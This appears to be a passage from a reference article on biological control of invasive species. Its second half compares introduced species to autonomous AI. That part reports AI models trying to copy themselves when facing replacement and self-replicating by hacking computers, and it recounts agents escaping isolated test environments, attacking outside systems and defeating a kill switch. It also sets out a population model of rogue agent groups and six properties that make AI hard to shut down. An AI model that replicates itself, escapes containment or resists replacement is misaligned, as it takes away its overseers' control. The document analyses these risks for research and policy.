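The yellow starthistle weevil shows how strict a regulator can be. In cages, with nothing else to eat, the insect can feed on safflower, an oil crop. In five open-field experiments it left safflower alone, and nobody had recorded it on the crop in Eurasia, where both are native. The American advisory group recommended release, but APHIS refused because the weevil might harm safflower. The agency has since approved the weevil, after years in which starthistle persisted on western rangeland.

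Testing and approval in the United States now take between three and 15 years and cost $1 million to $2 million, according to Undark. Wright called it "a long, convoluted, crazy process". Releases have fallen sharply worldwide since the 1990s. Some of that fall was intended, because many agents released in earlier decades had diets too broad to be acceptable now. The number of releases also depends on funding, which the rules do not control, so the fall alone cannot show that caution has gone too far.

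Abram, Franklin and colleagues (2024), in *Weighing consequences of action and inaction in invasive insect management*, argue that regulators often do not count the damage that builds up while they wait and an invading insect keeps spreading. Abram and colleagues want decision-makers to weigh the risks of both acting and not acting, and to count environmental and social effects as well as financial ones.

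Regulators lean towards refusal, plausibly because people can point to the decision if an approved insect damages a native plant, whereas nobody can be certain that a rejected insect would have saved a tree that later disappeared.

Hawaii's wiliwili trees were already dying in 2008, when researchers released a natural enemy of the gall wasp that was attacking them. If approval had taken 15 years from the wasp's arrival, the release would have come in 2020. North America's ash trees, which number about eight billion, face a similar threat from the emerald ash borer, an Asian beetle. Daniel Gruner, who studies the beetle's natural enemies, told Undark that most people accept some risk to native insects if the alternative is losing the ashes.

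Testing biological control agents before a pest arrives can reduce the harm caused by delay without lowering the standard. New Zealand did this with the samurai wasp, and British researchers are testing four parasitoids of the emerald ash borer, which has not yet become established in Britain. Governments have to guess which pests will arrive, and they will spend some of the money on pests that never do. But researchers can take the years they need without an outbreak spreading while they work.

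### Comparing native species with native species

Heimpel, Abram and colleagues (2024), in *A benefit–risk analysis for biological control introductions*, avoid putting a price on species by measuring both benefit and risk in native biodiversity. Their model describes the links between four kinds of organism:

- **The control agent**, which may attack the target and other species.
- **The target**, the invasive pest or weed that harms native species.
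- **Native species that may benefit** if the target declines.
- **Native species at risk** from the control agent.

Each native species also has a conservation value, which depends on its vulnerability to extinction, its role in the ecosystem, and its cultural importance. A small loss to a species near extinction can therefore matter more than a large loss to a common one.

The model also includes an indirect risk that Heimpel and colleagues call agent enrichment, in which an agent feeds on the target and becomes abundant without controlling it, as the knapweed flies did in Montana.

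A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why this last term matters. Suppose an invasive scale insect is expected to reduce a native shrub by 50%, and by only 10% if a control agent works. The shrub has a conservation value of 8, so success is worth 0.4 × 8 = 3.2. The agent also reduces a native insect with a value of 3 by 20%, which costs 0.6. The net benefit of success is 2.6. If the agent establishes but fails to control the scale, the shrub gains nothing. The agent stays abundant and reduces the native insect by 40%, at a cost of 1.2. If *p* is the chance that an established agent works, the expected result is

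2.6*p* − 1.2(1 − *p*).

This is positive only if *p* is above about 0.32. Whether an insect with a given diet is a good choice therefore depends on how likely it is to work, which a regulator who looks only at host range would miss.

Heimpel and colleagues applied their model to the vedalia beetle's release in the Galápagos Islands. The cottony cushion scale, which had ruined California's orange groves, had reached the islands and was attacking native plants, including mangroves and two groups found only in the Galápagos, the daisy trees *Scalesia* and the shrubs *Darwiniothamnus*. A committee asked entomologists at the Charles Darwin Research Station to find out whether the damage justified bringing in a foreign insect and how it might affect native wildlife.

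Entomologists chose the vedalia beetle to control cottony cushion scale in the Galápagos because it eats the scale in Australia and had controlled it in many countries, as the Charles Darwin Foundation's *A silent hero* explains. They released it in 2002, after years of research on its safety, in the first use of biological control in the islands. The foundation's *Using nature to bring back nature* calls it a famous victory. The foundation runs the station that did the work, so it is not a neutral judge, but the beetle's record elsewhere makes the claim credible.

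The Galápagos is an easy case for the model. The scale was harming rare plants, the beetle had a narrow diet, and it had usually worked in more than a century of releases. Most programmes have much less information. For a new parasitoid, someone would have to guess the chance of success, the harm to insects that nobody has counted, and the relative value of a moth and a tree. The model makes those guesses explicit and so easier to dispute, but its answer is no more accurate than they are. Heimpel and colleagues think the model can also be used on farms, where native species benefit if growers spray less.

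### Monitoring, and decisions that nobody can undo

Critics accept that doing nothing also causes harm, but argue that regulators cannot weigh harms and benefits that nobody measures after a release. Havens told Undark that understanding a project's ecological effects takes years or even decades of monitoring, and that cuts to American science budgets were making such monitoring harder to fund. *Transforming entomology to adapt to global concerns* records a 2021 student debate in which the team opposing introductions similarly criticized the lack of evaluation, and argued that tests of diet alone cannot predict an agent's effects.

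Practitioners largely agree that monitoring needs to improve. Sun and colleagues say it is sporadic because most of the money goes into finding and testing new agents. American release permits already require monitoring, but Hinz, Schwarzländer and colleagues said in 2014 that it was not always clear how much took place. They proposed requiring anyone who releases an agent to publish their monitoring results in a standard form.

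Writers disagree more about the permanence of introductions. iBiocontrol, which promotes biological control, lists "irreversible" among the method's disadvantages. Sun and colleagues answer that invasions are usually irreversible too. Hinz, Schwarzländer and colleagues add that a habitat does not return to its former state when managers stop using herbicide.

Both points are correct, but releasing and waiting are not equivalent, because a government that waits can still release the insect next year but cannot undo a release. Waiting is worthwhile if researchers use the time to learn more about the insect and the native species under threat can survive the delay. It gains very little if the tests are complete and the target is killing a rare tree.

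Monitoring results can also speed up later decisions. Paynter and others compared New Zealand's field surveys with the older laboratory tests and built a model that predicts attacks on a plant from an agent's performance on that plant relative to its performance on the target. The soda apple beetle's egg-laying on eggplant was about 0.3% of its egg-laying on the weed (0.2 versus 68). A regulator with such a model could treat that result differently from one of 50%, instead of refusing the insect because it laid any eggs on eggplant.

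## What the record has been said to show about autonomous AI

Some writers on artificial intelligence have taken an interest in introduced species, mainly because an insect cannot be recalled once it has settled in a new country. They worry about AI agents, software systems that pursue a task over many steps with little supervision. If AI agents could copy themselves onto other people's computers, their developers might be unable to remove them, just as Jamaica's planters were unable to remove the mongoose.

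### The cane toad and the off switch

In the essay *Invading Australia*, Oliver Sourbut, who writes mainly about AI and computer science, retells the cane toad's story in the vocabulary of AI testing. Somebody checked that the toad would eat cane beetles ("Behavioural evaluation, success!"), but in the fields the beetles lived at the top of the cane, where toads could not reach them ("Out of context failure!"). The toads kept breeding, and nobody has managed to push them back. Sourbut concludes that people should not let AI replicate even semi-autonomously without thinking very hard, because a single accident might be impossible to reverse.

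The part about the test does not match the history. Queensland's sugar bureau apparently never tried the toad on a local cane beetle and relied on results from Puerto Rico. It also had a published scientific paper, foreign reviewers and compliance with the quarantine rules, according to Live Science. Officials accepted a foreign result and endorsements in place of a test, so the toad had not passed a good test before it failed. For AI, a closer parallel (this reference's own) would be a company releasing a system because it had worked well for a different customer. This correction does not affect Sourbut's point about recall, which depends only on the toads' breeding.

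Sourbut also doubts that people could stop a runaway AI by releasing another AI to hunt it, because fighting one replicator with another "usually hasn't worked so far" and a method from biology might not work on software. The low success rate of introductions supports the claim about past attempts, but most of the failed introductions died out without creating a second plague. Sourbut's one counterexample is the cactus moth, which controlled prickly pear in Australia and left native plants there largely unharmed, but attacked native cacti in Florida.

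The wider argument is in *Un-unpluggability*, an earlier essay by Sourbut. British Foreign Office staff had asked whether people could simply unplug a dangerous AI, and Sourbut answered with six properties that make any system hard to shut down:

- **Rapidity:** it gains power faster than people can react.
- **Imperceptibility:** people do not notice its power, or the harm it is doing, until too late.
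- **Robustness:** it has no single part whose loss would stop the rest.
- **Dependence:** people rely on it, so removing it hurts them and some will resist.
- **Defence:** it can fight back or deter an attempt to remove it.
- **Expansionism:** it replicates or grows.

A system does not need all six, and enough of any one may be sufficient. Sourbut singles out expansionism because it often brings the others with it, and cites established invasive species as a case where people have had to learn to live with the result. But Sourbut expected the first practical trouble with AI to come from dependence, including emotional attachment to AI companions. The history of biological control is much less informative about that, because few people became attached to introduced species such as the cane toad.

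### Florida's pythons and abandoned machines

*Python Hunting*, a 2025 law article by Stone and Stone, starts from the Burmese pythons in the Florida Everglades. These snakes descend from pets that owners or breeders probably released, not from control agents. They have few natural predators there, and the article cites a finding that raccoon and opossum numbers have fallen by 99%. Florida cannot sue anyone, because nobody knows who released the first snakes and no pet owner could pay for the damage.

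Stone and Stone expect the same gap in the law when owners abandon machines that run on AI. One of their examples is a self-driving taxi that earns fares, pays for its own power and keeps working after its owner has gone out of business. They mainly recommend that every such machine be required to stop eventually, by itself or because someone stops it, and that the rules provide for collecting money in advance for bounties and clean-up. They also propose licences for inventors, products, manufacturers and owners, with tags on individual machines, much as Florida licenses exotic animals.

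Japan's experience on Amami Oshima bears on both of Stone and Stone's recommendations, although they do not discuss it. Bounties failed to stop the mongooses there because trappers went where the animals were plentiful. A bounty on stray robots might likewise clear the city streets but leave the robots that are harder to catch. Collecting money in advance looks sounder, since taxpayers paid to remove the mongooses on Amami.

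Stone and Stone acknowledge that a machine, unlike a snake, may never die of old age. The more important difference is that a pair of pythons can become thousands, while an abandoned taxi cannot reproduce. Stone and Stone answer that AI-driven machines may one day build other machines. Until then, new robots have to come from factories, which governments can inspect.

### When a population of AI agents would grow

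Two groups have gone beyond the analogy and used mathematics from ecology. In *The Ecology of AI Risk*, Geist, Meyer and colleagues (2026) propose judging the risk from AI with indicators from theoretical ecology. They derive three indicators from models of populations and ecosystems to illustrate the method, and discuss its limitations.

Separately, Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, ask when a group of misbehaving AI agents would grow and when it would die out. Such a group gains members by gaining access to computers and running more AI agents there, or by recruiting AI agents that are already running. It loses them when money runs out, access expires or defenders shut them down. If each AI agent works alone, the number *N* changes according to

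*τ* d*N*/d*t* = *N*(*κq* − *μ*),

where *τ* is the length of one round of attempts, *q* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, *κ* is the average number of new AI agents per success, and *μ* is the share lost in each round. The group grows only if *q* is above *μ*/*κ*. Its size makes no difference, because gains and losses rise together.

Cooperation changes this. If the whole group works on one shared attempt, a larger group has a better chance of success, so *q* becomes *p*(*N*), a probability that rises with *N*. Crawley and Tanaka treat the attempt as a search through branching possibilities. Each further step multiplies the number of paths to explore, so extra AI agents help, but by less and less. Their formula for the chance of success has the form

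*p*(*N*) = 1 − (1 − *p*₀)(*N*/*N*₀)^(−*a*),

where *p*₀ is the chance for a group of size *N*₀ and *a* measures how much extra members help.

As an invented example, suppose a group of AI agents loses 30% of its members in each round and each success adds two agents per member. The group then grows only if its success rate is above 0.3/2, or 15%. If a group of ten succeeds 5% of the time and *a* is 0.05, it shrinks by about a fifth per round. A group of 1,000 succeeds about 25% of the time and grows by about a fifth. The break-even size is about 93 agents, although the individual agents are equally capable in both groups.

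Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after the ecologist who found in 1932 that goldfish survive longer in a group than alone. Small insect releases can fail for a similar reason, though nine mongooses were enough to establish a population in Jamaica.

Testing a handful of AI agents therefore cannot show that thousands would be safe. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has already run about 10,000 at once on one mathematical problem. Crawley and Tanaka want developers to enlarge such groups gradually in controlled settings, measure how their hacking ability rises with numbers, and repeat the measurements for each new generation of models. The knapweed flies are a partial parallel because their harm came from their numbers, not their diet.

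Crawley and Tanaka call their model a toy theory, and two of its assumptions favour growth. The AIs never run short of computers to run on, and defenders are no more likely to notice a large group than a small one. A real population would probably run short of computers, as the vedalia beetle ran out of scale insects, and become easier to notice as it grew.

### Copying, spread and recall

The introduced insects and toads became permanent because they bred without human control, spread beyond where they were released, and were hard to remove. The comparison would fully apply only to an AI system that did the same. Whether a system could do so depends largely on who holds its weights, the file of numbers that determines how a model behaves. A company may keep the weights on its own computers and let people use the model over the internet (a hosted model), or publish the weights for anyone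 to download (an open-weight model).

AI models can already copy themselves under test conditions. Stone and Stone cite a January 2025 report that an OpenAI model had tried to copy itself to other servers when faced with replacement. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) found that language models could break into computers and set up copies of themselves on them. Britain's AI Security Institute tests for this ability as an early sign that a system might evade human control.

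But a copied AI model may not last, just as many released insects never established. It needs a computer powerful enough to run it, and either someone has to pay for that computer or its owner has to miss the theft. *The Next Ecology*, a 2026 forum post, puts the equipment for one of the most advanced models at around a million dollars. It therefore predicts that open-weight models will be the first to sustain themselves, perhaps by the end of 2027. That date is one writer's guess, but there is better evidence that models of a given ability keep getting cheaper to run.

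AI agents have already spread beyond where their developer put them. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) recounts that in July 2026 about 1,200 of them were taking part in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests, which should have been isolated. They attacked outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI improved its security, but agents escaped again in September, and the company paused training for a second time (Kahn, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, 2026). The two escapes happened about two months apart, whereas the cactus moth took 32 years to get from Nevis to Florida.

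OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) dates the September pause from 20 September to 1 October. In October, the company had announced that its most advanced models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). The November account sets out safeguards for research, use inside the company, and public release. Training stops automatically if monitors detect that the model has reached the internet. A central control can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

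Recall is therefore where hosted models differ most from insects. In June 2026 the US government suspended access to two of the most advanced models of the AI company Anthropic, and access returned about eighteen days later. In July OpenAI withdrew a model from its own staff after limited use. No government has ever withdrawn and restored an established insect that quickly. However, TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that OpenAI's kill switch failed in the September escape, and the 35-second figure describes the system that the company built afterwards.

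Nobody can recall an open-weight model, because thousands of people may have the file. People have to copy it for it to spread, much as ranchers carried thistle weevils to new pastures. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* warns that if such a model could also copy itself, there would be "no single off switch".

| | Established control agent | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
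|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the copies | The insects themselves | The developer, unless the model escapes | Anyone with the file |
| Where it can spread | Wherever food and climate allow | The developer's computers, with escapes in 2026 | Any computer powerful enough |
| Recall | Rare, slow and expensive | Usually quick, but a switch has failed | Not possible |
| Changes after release | Evolution only | The developer can retrain or restrict it | Users can alter their own copies |

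The Institute for Security and Technology's *Something Mysterious Is Happening* counts an AI system as out of control only if it has gone beyond its authorised limits and cannot be returned to a safe state. Most biological control agents, including the useful ones, have met the second condition since the day they established. The cassava wasp never went beyond its authorised limits, so it does not meet the definition.

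### Where the comparison holds

The parallels and contrasts that follow are this reference's own, except where a source is named.

Most of the worst damage in biological control came from animals with broad diets, such as the mongoose, the wolfsnail and the toad. The most advanced AI models are also built to be generalists, because customers want one system that can do many jobs. An AI agent's closest equivalent to a diet is the accounts, tools and computers it can use. A developer can restrict these, and the record of specialist insects is a reasonable argument for doing so. The argument has limits because the thistle weevils and the cactus moth also harmed non-target species despite their fairly narrow diets.

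Attacks on untested plants also have a close match in AI. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that, in limited use inside the company, failed in new ways that the tests before deployment had missed. The company paused access and used the failures to design new tests. Weed researchers improved their lists of test plants in the same way, but they could not recall the insects they had already released.

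The difference between fundamental and realised host range also applies to AI. A model that behaves well in ordinary use resembles an insect that ignores a plant while its preferred food is nearby, as the broom seed beetle did in choice tests.

Biological control introductions received little monitoring. Hosted models should be easier to monitor, since the developer's computers can record what every user asks and what every AI agent does. When people run a model on their own machines, its developer has no such record, and harm may go unnoticed, as the loss of caterpillars can when nobody counts them.

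*Interactive Alignment* (2026) also compares AI agents to bacteria, which can pass antibiotic resistance between species on small rings of DNA. Agents might similarly pass on useful strategies through text, code and files without sharing any ancestry. The paper also draws on antibiotic resistance to argue that weak defences let rogue AI agents learn what works. Australia's toads evolved to travel faster at the invasion front, which shows that a released population can change after testing.

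### Where it breaks down

Most releases did no known harm, and an essay based on the cane toad leaves this out. Someone writing about the cassava wasp could just as easily conclude that releasing self-spreading agents saves harvests with almost no downside. Neither example is a sound basis for a forecast about software.

Developers can design and retrain a model, options that biological control workers never had with species such as the mongoose. This advantage is limited because developers do not write a model's behaviour line by line. Sourbut argues in *Un-unpluggability* that, without understanding how an algorithm works inside, nobody can give general guarantees about it from watching what it does. Weed researchers' best guide to which plants an agent might attack is the target weed's family tree, and developers have no equivalent for judging which untried tasks resemble dangerous ones.

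Cage tests usually exaggerate the danger from an insect, whereas OpenAI's tests understated the danger from a model, at least in the July case. The bacterial comparison has a deeper limit, according to *Interactive Alignment*, because AI agents can plan ahead. The paper therefore suggests comparing them with insurgents, whose success depends partly on staying hidden among a much larger population. A caged beetle cannot hold back in anticipation of release, so biological control probably makes testing AI look easier than it is in this respect.

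Copies of a model are also more alike than insects are. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* notes that AI agents can reproduce the same systematic errors across a group. One fault could appear in thousands of places at once. By contrast, some red-bellied blacksnakes survived the cane toads because individual snakes differed. Uniformity could also help defenders, since a method that stops one copy may stop the rest.

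### Critics of biological analogies

Some scholars object to describing AI as a living thing. In *Darwin in the machine*, Nugen examined evolutionary language in evolutionary computing, artificial life and research on existential risk. Nugen argues that such language encourages people to see AI systems as separate, autonomous creatures, and takes ideas from evolutionary biology out of their scholarly context. The objection applies to "AI as a species", but less so to Crawley and Tanaka's model, which needs only gains and losses and would work for stolen accounts as well as for goldfish.

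A second criticism is the lack of evidence. Jascha Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support, including speculative calculations of catastrophic tipping points, according to Human-IST's *AI going rogue?* (2026). A threshold for runaway growth is that kind of calculation, and nobody has measured the numbers that Crawley and Tanaka's version requires. The review appeared in February 2026, before OpenAI's AI agents attacked outside companies. Escape from a test environment is therefore no longer speculative, but it remains speculative that escaped agents could form a self-sustaining population.

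The analogy can also be used against AI safeguards. *Beware of the AI Cane Toads* (2026), a personal blog post, compares the safety measures themselves to the toads. In its account, people add filters and refusal training to control the risks of AI, trust the result too much, and drive users towards models with fewer restrictions. That argument is coherent, but the comparison with toads adds nothing to it, because content filters do not reproduce. Since the same story can be used to argue for or against stricter safeguards, it is not evidence for either position.

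Comparisons can influence policy. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* collects 55 for AI, including organism, animal, evolutionary process and environmental pollutant. It cites a 2011 experiment in which people who read about crime as a "beast" favoured law enforcement more than people who read about it as a "virus", though most of the second group favoured it too. Comparing AI to invasive species may have a similar effect. Stone and Stone begin with pythons and arrive at permits, tags and bounties. Someone who began with faulty products might have arrived at recalls and warranties, which suit a hosted model better.

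Other work applies ecological ideas to AI without comparing it to an introduced animal. *Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) draws on public health and climate change, where effects feed back on their causes and one failure can set off others. Godsoe and Postlethwaite (2025), who lead a New Zealand project on AI and its environment, argue that nobody can evaluate an AI system apart from the setting it works in, because accurate predictions are much easier to get than good outcomes. For instance, counts of beetles in toad stomachs in Puerto Rico were not enough to predict what would happen to Queensland's cane.
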